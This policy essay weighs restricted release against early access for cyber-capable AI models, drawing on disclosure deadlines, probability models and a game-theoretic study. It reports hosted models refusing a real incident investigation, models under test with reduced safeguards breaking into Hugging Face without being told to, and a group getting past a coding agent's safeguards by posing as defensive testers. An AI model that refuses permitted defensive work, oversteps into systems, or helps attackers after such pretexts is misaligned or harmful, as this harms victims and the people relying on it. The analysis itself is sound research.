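Commey describes these results as elementary, and they depend on each group finding substitutes independently, which is doubtful. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, attackers and defenders got the same substitute on the same day. Any remaining difference in speed has to come from skill, money, or routes that only one side can use, such as stealing weights for attackers and applying for vetted access for defenders. A developer can therefore raise λ_D by granting vetted access to more defenders and granting it sooner.

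Nobody has measured either rate. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a poor guide to them because, as Commey points out, downloading a model is different from using it to carry out an attack or deploy a defence.

### Skilled attackers and opportunists

The comparison so far leaves out opportunists. Withholding a model can stop them even when it fails to stop skilled attackers, because they have few other ways to get it. Their λ is therefore close to zero, and releasing the model gives them nearly all of its usefulness.

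Opportunists can make withholding a model the better choice even if each of them is weak. Take the baseline rates over one year and suppose the model is equally useful to everyone. Release then adds 0.50 units of capability to defenders, 0.39 to skilled attackers and 1 to opportunists. Suppose also that each unit prevents 4 units of harm when defenders have it and causes 3 when skilled attackers do (both figures are invented). Without opportunists, release is better because it prevents 1.99 units of harm and causes 1.16. But if each unit causes more than 0.83 units of harm when opportunists have it, little more than a quarter of the figure for skilled attackers, release does more harm than good. Commey also adds a one-off penalty for releasing weights that nobody can recall, which makes release harder to justify.

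Withholding the model doesn't hinder a state that already has an adequate substitute. Release is then better if the yearly benefit to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra opportunists, exceeds ρ times the one-off loss from release. If ρ is 0.35 and the one-off loss is 10 units, the net benefit must exceed 3.5 units a year.

If criminals rent out access to a large open-weight model, opportunists' λ rises and the case for restriction weakens even against them.

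### Does publication help defence less in AI than in software?

The debate over GPT-2 raised an earlier form of this question. Researchers who wanted to publish similar models argued, borrowing from software security, that attackers would build the models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that these arguments might not apply to AI.

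In their account, disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because others are likely to find it anyway and the vendor can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. AI misuse often exploits something much harder to change. In one case, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive someone at the company by phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can change. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. At the far extreme, a uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

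Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security. Their argument applies less to a hacking model than to a voice cloner, since defenders can use a hacking model to find flaws and write patches. But their description of patching now looks too optimistic, given the backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported but maintainers have not yet patched.

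Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. These attackers gain most from publication, and who falls in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it, working code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. They therefore object to judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

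Another of their arguments challenges Commey's model, which takes λ_S as given even though it partly depends on rivals' releases. Developers often say that withholding is pointless because someone else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, together they make that expectation come true. Withholding might therefore achieve a lot if every company did it, even if it would achieve little if only one did. But the Chinese companies that publish the leading open-weight models would have to take part, and no company can arrange that alone.

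### When safeguards blocked the defenders

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team wanted to use AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models that other companies run on their own servers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

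The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would usually take, and the attack data and passwords never left the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers whose models had refused.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident happened during a test of its own models. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models were running with reduced safeguards and says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The intruding models therefore had looser restrictions than the models the investigators first tried to use.

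Some people drew a broad conclusion from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, said that they let defenders work without asking permission. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, saying that the experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

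The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct a real defender during an emergency, and that an open model can be good enough for analysing a log. It is much weaker evidence about withholding a new model, because the refusals came from models that were already available. Commey adds that the accounts don't show that publicly releasing any weights would have prevented the intrusion. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same log, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exception. Hugging Face also found its substitute quickly because, unlike most hospitals, it had the computers and engineers to run a very large model.

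A software company called OpenCode had a similar problem in October, according to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*. During a 48-hour attack, hosted models helped at first, but then their filters started blocking requests. OpenCode had already applied to OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders and happened to be accepted while the attack was under way.

In the article, two Yale law students want the American government to arrange emergency access for victims, with monitoring and a limit of perhaps 72 hours. The government could check many applicants quickly, since nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure already use CISA's free scanning service. But an attacker might pose as a victim or break into a victim's account, so Commey's version ties permission to a particular incident, confines the work to an isolated workspace and keeps records that nobody can secretly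 alter.

The same difficulty in telling defenders from attackers can also help attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, carried out with Anthropic's coding agent by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The group got the model to help by pretending to do defensive testing. A safeguard that relies on what users say about themselves can therefore let in a skilled liar while turning away an honest investigator. Checking identities before an emergency is more reliable, but it only helps defenders who have already applied.

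### Who doesn't get early access?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to about fifty organisations, mostly large American companies. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) contrast them with hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These run old systems, spend too little on security and struggle to hire specialists. In the past, many escaped attack because there were too few skilled attackers to target them, but cheap automated attacks could end that protection.

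Withholding a model can also hurt small software teams. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security firm AISLE, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that large organisations can make up for restricted access with staff and money, while small ones need AI because they lack staff. Much of the world's software depends on such teams, so their weaknesses affect everyone who uses their code.

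The June expansion of Project Glasswing brought in suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but each new member had to meet security requirements first, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). The requirements make a leak less likely, but they may also exclude the organisations with the worst security. ComplexDiscovery's partial list of members' countries includes fourteen, nearly all wealthy.

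Defenders abroad can also lose access they already have. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and international access to Fable resumed on 1 July. A measure reportedly meant to stop hackers also cut off allied defenders for nearly three weeks, while anyone with an open-weight model could keep using it.

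Withholding a model hurts defenders less when they lack basic protection. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI-run attacks seen so far mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital can find those problems without Mythos Preview, but it still needs somebody to fix them.

### Turning access into protection

Ee and Kraprayoon support temporary restriction but argue that defenders will waste the time unless governments help them use it. They compare this with China's Covid policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Many vulnerable old people were still unvaccinated when the policy ended, and a wave of deaths followed. Their model for doing better is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. It has three parts:

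- **Triage.** Officials decide whom to help first. They can choose by reach, since better tools at one cloud or security provider protect thousands of customers. They can also choose by consequence, starting with power, water, transport and communications, and with systems that would take longest to restore. Widely shared software needs early attention too.
- **Translation.** Developers and operators turn a model into tools that work in a particular setting. A water company can't safely try an experimental tool on live pumps, so national laboratories would provide digital twins, which are software copies of its control systems. An American programme called UPGRADE is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.
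- **Distribution.** Engineers work alongside the operators until the tools are running. A national service scheme could train some of them.

Choosing whom to help by reach can give a different answer from choosing by consequence. Helping a large cloud provider may protect many offices quickly but do nothing for a water plant whose old equipment isn't connected to the cloud. The plan also takes time, because a hospital has to supervise a new tool and fit it into its routines, which it probably couldn't do in the 63 days that Glasswing's first partners had.

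Developers have started on parts of this. In September, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to subsidise its security models for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, non-profits and banks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* reports that a pilot scheme adds training and hands-on help. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was also doing more than giving defenders access.

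The early results come from experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's national response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had observed. The EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. This is OpenAI's own account. Specialist agencies also know how to act on a flaw once it is found, so their success doesn't show that a small hospital could do the same.

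### Wide access or restriction?

Baloo argues that restrictions hurt security teams much more than they hinder attackers. A team needs to understand an attack to judge how serious a flaw is, so blocking offensive work also blocks defence. She compares the restrictions with the American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. Her firm sells security tools, so it has an interest in the outcome. The comparison is also imperfect, because encryption mostly protects people, while a model that writes exploits can be used to attack them.

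Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity scholar, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that AI suits defence better in the long run, because it is good at spotting patterns and poor at the creativity and deception that difficult attacks require. He sees an opportunity for attackers mainly while defenders are slow to adopt AI. If he is right, every month that restrictions delay defenders' adoption gives attackers another month of that opportunity.

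But Maschmeyer also thinks that AI changes least for the most advanced state attackers, who already have those skills. Opportunists would therefore benefit most from public release, and they are the attackers restriction can stop. Baloo herself accepts that a capable model lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and that restrictions can slow this down. Open-weight models that can substitute for closed ones at finding flaws may not match the best closed models at building exploits, so withholding can still deny attackers a valuable capability.

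The organisations left out of early access are also poorly placed to benefit from a public release. A small hospital and the amateurs who might attack it would get the model on the same day. The amateurs could start immediately, while the hospital would have to find staff, test the tool and schedule repairs. Vetted access with practical help is better for such a hospital than public release, if it arrives before attackers find a substitute.

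The case for public release is stronger when skilled attackers already have an adequate substitute, defenders can put the model to work quickly, and vetting denies many of them access. A developer's preference is weak evidence of whether these conditions hold. Commey notes that selling restricted access can be profitable whether or not it improves security, and that publishing weights can benefit a company while misuse harms others. Records of how many defenders apply for access, how long they wait, and how often safeguards block legitimate work would be more informative.

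## How long should a delay last, and what should end it?

Even a delay that favours defenders has to end, and software security has the longest experience of choosing when. Whoever finds a flaw must decide how long to give the vendor before telling the public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this as two decisions. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets how long it will keep the flaw secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch, knowing how long the secrecy will last.

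A limited delay is usually better than immediate publication or permanent secrecy. If the coordinator publishes at once, attackers can use the flaw while the vendor is still working on a fix. If it never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the engineering work while its customers suffer most of the losses from attacks. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to finish sooner, since attacks get much worse once the flaw is public.

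An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose finishing a patch in p days costs the vendor 8,100/p units, so halving the time doubles the cost. Until the patch arrives, attacks cause losses of 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 16 units a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses and chooses p to minimize its own total cost.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of writing it | Losses from attacks | Total |
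|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | day 180 | 45 | 180 | 225 |
| 90 days | day 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 30 days | day 45 | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Immediate publication | day 45 | 180 | 720 | 900 |

With a 90-day deadline, the vendor finishes on the last day, because one more day would save it about 1 unit of engineering but cost it 4 in losses. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor still takes 45 days, because working any faster would cost more than it saves, so users are exposed to everybody for the 15 days after the deadline. The example's numbers were chosen to make 90 days the best deadline, and other numbers would give a different answer.

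### Do deadlines speed up patching?

The theory doesn't imply a delay of exactly 90 days. CERT/CC usually waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero chose 90 when it started in 2014, and Landolt and colleagues now call 90 days, with a possible extension of 30, the industry norm. Since 2021, when a vendor patches in time, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing technical details so that users can install the patch.

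There is some evidence that publication makes vendors hurry. Arora, Telang and two colleagues found in 2010 that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. But the 90-day limit applied throughout those years, so it cannot explain the improvement by itself.

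The newest evidence is less encouraging. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed at most 39% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported up to May, even though at least 90 days had passed since each report. A deadline works on a vendor that could fix flaws faster and has chosen not to, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on them.

Deadlines also put no pressure on the people who install patches. Canann's later model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, includes users who weigh the protection an update offers against the burden of installing it. An AI developer that gives selected defenders early access has to consider all these people at once, and it cannot set a separate deadline for each flaw.

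### The chance of finishing first

Commey points out that early access has the same structure as an embargo. In early access, the selected defenders take the vendor's place, and the risk that attackers find a substitute model replaces the risk of rediscovery. His Proposition 5 gives the chance that an early-access window produces a head start.

Suppose selected defenders get a model today and the developer will release it to everyone after t years. Defenders have a head start if they finish deploying protection before the release and before attackers find an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate of m per year, taking 1/m years on average, and that attackers find a substitute at a constant rate of s per year.

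1. The chance that defenders are still working after u years is e^(−mu). The chance that they finish in the next short interval, du, is therefore m × e^(−mu) × du.
2. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−su). If the two are independent, the chance of both is m × e^(−(m + s)u) × du.
3. Adding this up over every moment from 0 to t gives

chance of a head start = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

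The first factor is the chance that defenders would win if the developer never released the model. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time the window closes. A longer window raises only the second, which can't exceed 1.

Suppose defenders need 77 days to write and install a patch. That combines Anthropic's two weeks for writing a patch with the 63 days that Landolt and colleagues use as the average time to remedy a flaw in the software sector. Suppose attackers need 167 days to find a substitute, the middle of AISI's four-to-seven-month estimate of the open-weight lag. Then m is 4.74 and s is about 2.19. The last column shows the result if defenders took half as long.

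| Window | Chance of a head start, defenders need 77 days | Chance of a head start, defenders need 38.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 63 days, as for Glasswing's first partners | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 90 days | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 168 days | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Doubling a 90-day window to 180 days would raise the chance from 0.56 to 0.66. Halving the time defenders need would raise it to 0.77 without extra delay. Funding maintainers and engineers may therefore help more than extra weeks of secrecy.

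Each additional day also helps less than the one before. In the first column, an extra day adds about 1.3 percentage points at the start, and this gain halves roughly every 37 days. Waiting another day makes sense while that gain, multiplied by the value of a head start, is more than the loss from a day's delay. If a head start is worth 200 times that loss, the best window is about 50 days, and at 1,000 times it is about 135 days. Below 77 times, the developer should release the model immediately if the head start is the only benefit of waiting.

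A long window can do very little to help defenders if they are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance of a head start, and an unlimited window would raise that chance only slightly.

### Where the formula strains

The formula assumes that a side that hasn't finished yet has the same chance of finishing each day, which isn't realistic for defenders or attackers. A large company can't test and install a patch in an afternoon, and an open-weight developer with five months of training left has almost no chance of finishing this week. If defenders always took exactly 77 days and attackers exactly 167, a 30-day window would never give defenders a head start and a 90-day window always would, whereas the formula gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.56.

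The time attackers need to build a substitute and the time defenders need to write patches may not be independent either. A newly published training method could help both in the same week. Attackers may also have several routes to the capability. If a second route were as fast as waiting for an open-weight model, the chance that defenders get a head start in a 90-day window would fall from 0.56 to 0.47.

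Both inputs only approximate the quantities in the formula. The 77-day figure excludes flaws that nobody has repaired, and AISI's lag does not measure how long a particular attacker would need.

Commey also models a single representative deployment and leaves out faulty patches, leaks by the selected defenders and differences in how quickly organisations act, so a result of 0.56 doesn't mean that 56% of hospitals would be safe. The formula counts protection that arrives one day after the release as a failure, even if the delay has cut months of exposure to a day. A developer that wants to know how much harm a delay prevents also needs the earlier calculation of exposure.

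### A game in which the laboratory moves first

Landolt and colleagues built a game to find how long a laboratory should delay an attacker's access to a new model. The game has 48 rounds, each representing a week. The laboratory moves first. It can release the model to both attacker and defender at once, give it to the defender some number of rounds before the attacker, or withhold it from both for the whole game. A side without the new model uses the previous one.

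The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws, and each can take one action per round. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch at a steady 11% a round, so full coverage takes about nine rounds. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also reverse-engineer it to create an exploit. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users who still lack the patch.

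Most steps can fail, and the chance of success depends on the model. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, attempts to write an exploit succeed 26% of the time and attempts to test a patch succeed 37% of the time. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last round, using the best moves in each round to find the best moves in the round before it. They do this for every possible window and choose the window with the highest payoff, which is the defender's score minus a penalty for each round of delay.

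When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's score barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is roughly the damage from a week of attacks on users with no protection. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of tasks. Better AI makes the first attack come sooner, but users install patches no faster.

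Their estimates of what each model can do also matter. Dividing 1 by each chance of success gives the average number of rounds a step takes. The averages below are for a single flaw, with both sides using the same model.

| Model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Patch fully installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | round 39 | round 35 | round 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | round 14 | round 15 | round 24 |
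| Claude Mythos Preview | round 7 | round 10 | round 19 |

With GPT-4o, the defender on average ships the patch before the attacker has an exploit, despite having more to do. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit three rounds before the patch ships and twelve before everyone has installed it. These averages do not reproduce the results of the main version of the game because they leave out its second flaw and the chance to copy a patch. Between the two models, the estimated chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose about threefold. Attacks therefore increased partly because the newer model's estimated gains were larger in offence than in defence, and a model that improved mainly at patching might give a different result.

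Early access for the defender did much better than equal access. With the defender on Mythos Preview and the attacker still on Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's score improved from −13.22 to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.26. A temporary lead achieved nearly as much. The best window was 24 rounds, or 168 days, which improved the score by 3.48 and brought the frequency down to 0.27. (It is a coincidence that this almost matches the 167 days in the earlier illustration.)

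### How far can we trust the 168 days?

The chances of success came from GPT-5.1, which played a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts read benchmark results and other evidence, then estimated how often each model would succeed at each step. To account for their disagreements, Landolt and colleagues drew new estimates at random 150 times for each pair of successive models and solved the game again each time. Giving the defender early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. But five versions of one model may share the same mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

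The best window length varies more than the choice of early access. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 12 rounds with one flaw and 24 with two, because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time. Real maintainers work in parallel, but they have thousands of flaws, and the game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws.

Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of assumed values and chose 0.05 units per round, from the part of the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. At that rate, a 24-round window costs 1.2 units and brings a benefit of 3.48. If each round cost more than 0.145 units, a 24-round window would be worse than releasing the model to everyone immediately. A company that loses a lot of revenue while it waits, or thinks the public loses a lot, would choose a shorter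 window.

The game also leaves out leaks and rival laboratories, so the attacker is certain to remain on the older model until the window closes. Mythos Preview, however, had a rival after sixteen days. At the constant rate from the earlier illustration, there is a 37% chance that attackers would still lack a substitute after 168 days. Including the risk of an early substitute would make a long window less valuable and might make a short one the best choice.

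Another simplification is that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. This makes defence look too easy. The attacker also never worries about the cost of an attack, which exaggerates the harm. Landolt and colleagues treat the result as support for early access rather than as a recommended number of days.

### When early access is not the best choice

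Early access has a less secure lead in Commey's broader comparison of four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing its weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Unlike the game, his model includes substitutes and opportunists. It also includes the benefits of public access, such as privacy and competition, and a one-off loss from publishing weights, since they can't be withdrawn afterwards.

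The best policy depends on how much harm misuse does and how quickly attackers find substitutes. When opportunists do very little harm, minimal restrictions are best, because safeguards mostly hinder honest users. When misuse is moderate, publishing with safeguards is best, and this holds over a wider range as attackers find substitutes faster. With more misuse, early access for defenders is best. Permanent control is best when misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find another route.

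Commey then varied thirteen inputs together within chosen ranges and recorded the best policy at each of 2,048 points. He repeated this with narrower and wider ranges. The table's wide-range figure for early access is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
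| Selected defenders first, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Weights published with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Permanent control won 7.7% of the time with the narrow ranges and more than four times as often with the wide ranges, although the model was the same. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Of the 642 wins for early access, 118 were by less than 0.01 units, while the median margin across all policies was 0.227.

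The model is even less informative about how long early access should last. With Commey's baseline inputs, the best window is 1.72 years, but he capped the window at two years and warns against treating the result as a recommendation. In some cases where attackers find substitutes more than about twice as fast as defenders, the best window is either a few days or nearly two years. Both beat immediate publication with safeguards by less than 0.01 units, so a very small change in an input could switch the best window from one to the other.

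His windows may also be longer because they end with the publication of a model's weights, which nobody can reverse. Glasswing's first window ended when Anthropic released a model on its own servers. Anthropic could still withdraw that model, so there was less to gain from delaying its release.

### A date or a milestone?

If a developer can't calculate how many days a delay should last, it can end the delay when defenders reach certain milestones. Commey favours this approach and suggests milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software relies on, and support for organisations that could not otherwise install fixes.

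Suppose the developer in the earlier illustration uses a milestone, ending the delay as soon as either defenders finish or attackers get a substitute. The chance of a head start is then 0.68, as high as with an unlimited window, but the delay lasts only 53 days on average. A fixed window of 168 days gives a slightly lower chance and lasts more than three times as long.

The developer gets the full benefit only if it notices both events. It can see a rival's release but may never learn of a theft. It can count published patches, but most organisations don't announce when they install one. Ending the delay when a skilled attacker finds a substitute is also a problem, because opportunists may still have none and a public release would give them one.

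Somebody also has to decide how many defenders must finish before the delay ends. If each organisation independently takes 77 days on average, at the constant rate used above, half will finish within 53 days, 90% within 177 days and 99% within 355 days. A developer that waits for every hospital will probably never release the model, so a workable milestone has to specify particular systems or allow for some defenders finishing late.

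Anthropic based its release milestone on its own safeguards rather than on defenders' repairs. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, it planned to make Mythos generally available only once safeguards could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It released Claude Fable 5 a week after saying that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet built strong enough safeguards. Anthropic both set the condition and judged when it had met it. A milestone based on repairs would have kept the model closed for longer, since most of the vulnerability reports Anthropic had sent to open-source projects were still unresolved in November.

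A date is easier to check than a milestone and gives everyone the same time to plan. It also keeps pressure on defenders, as the disclosure deadline does on vendors, whereas a milestone may give them a reason to be slow. A security company with exclusive use of a powerful model can sell better services than its competitors, and it loses that advantage when it reports that the work is finished. The developer, however, may be tempted to declare the milestone met too early because a rival is about to release something similar.

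Combining the two avoids some of these problems. The developer could set a latest release date, name the repairs that would allow an earlier one, and have an outside body check them. Commey also lists events that should reopen the decision: new foreign open-weight models, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people have removed its safeguards, and failure to deploy the promised protection. A comparable open-weight model weakens the case for waiting, while unfinished repairs may call for either more time or more help for defenders, depending on why they have fallen behind.

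### What the American order provides

The main American policy on early access has a time limit but no milestone. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
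- It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

In the text of the order, the 30 days come before the partners get access, though some news reports described them as a period before public release, including Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) and the article in The Next Web. The order sets no length for the partners' access before release and no condition for ending it. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer the government a single day or none. The order also bars using this section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

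A May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump declined to sign the draft on 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, June 2026). An earlier Fortune article, citing Politico, says that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had told him the voluntary checks might become a licensing system in practice.

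Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source who credits Sacks with securing both the shorter period and the voluntary framework, when some people wanted the framework to be mandatory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports another concern, that 90 days of government access might stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. None of these reported reasons relates to how long defenders take to repair their systems.

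The shorter period may nevertheless help defenders outside the government, because they can't start work until the government's period ends. Suppose a developer would otherwise have given its partners access immediately, for 90 days, with the same 77 and 167 days as before. Their chance of a head start would be 0.56. If the government has sole access for the first 30 days, attackers have a month longer to find a substitute, and the partners' chance falls to 0.47. After 90 days of government access, it would be 0.33. Government testing doesn't delay the partners if it happens while the developer is still running its own tests, and agencies can use that time to protect their own systems.
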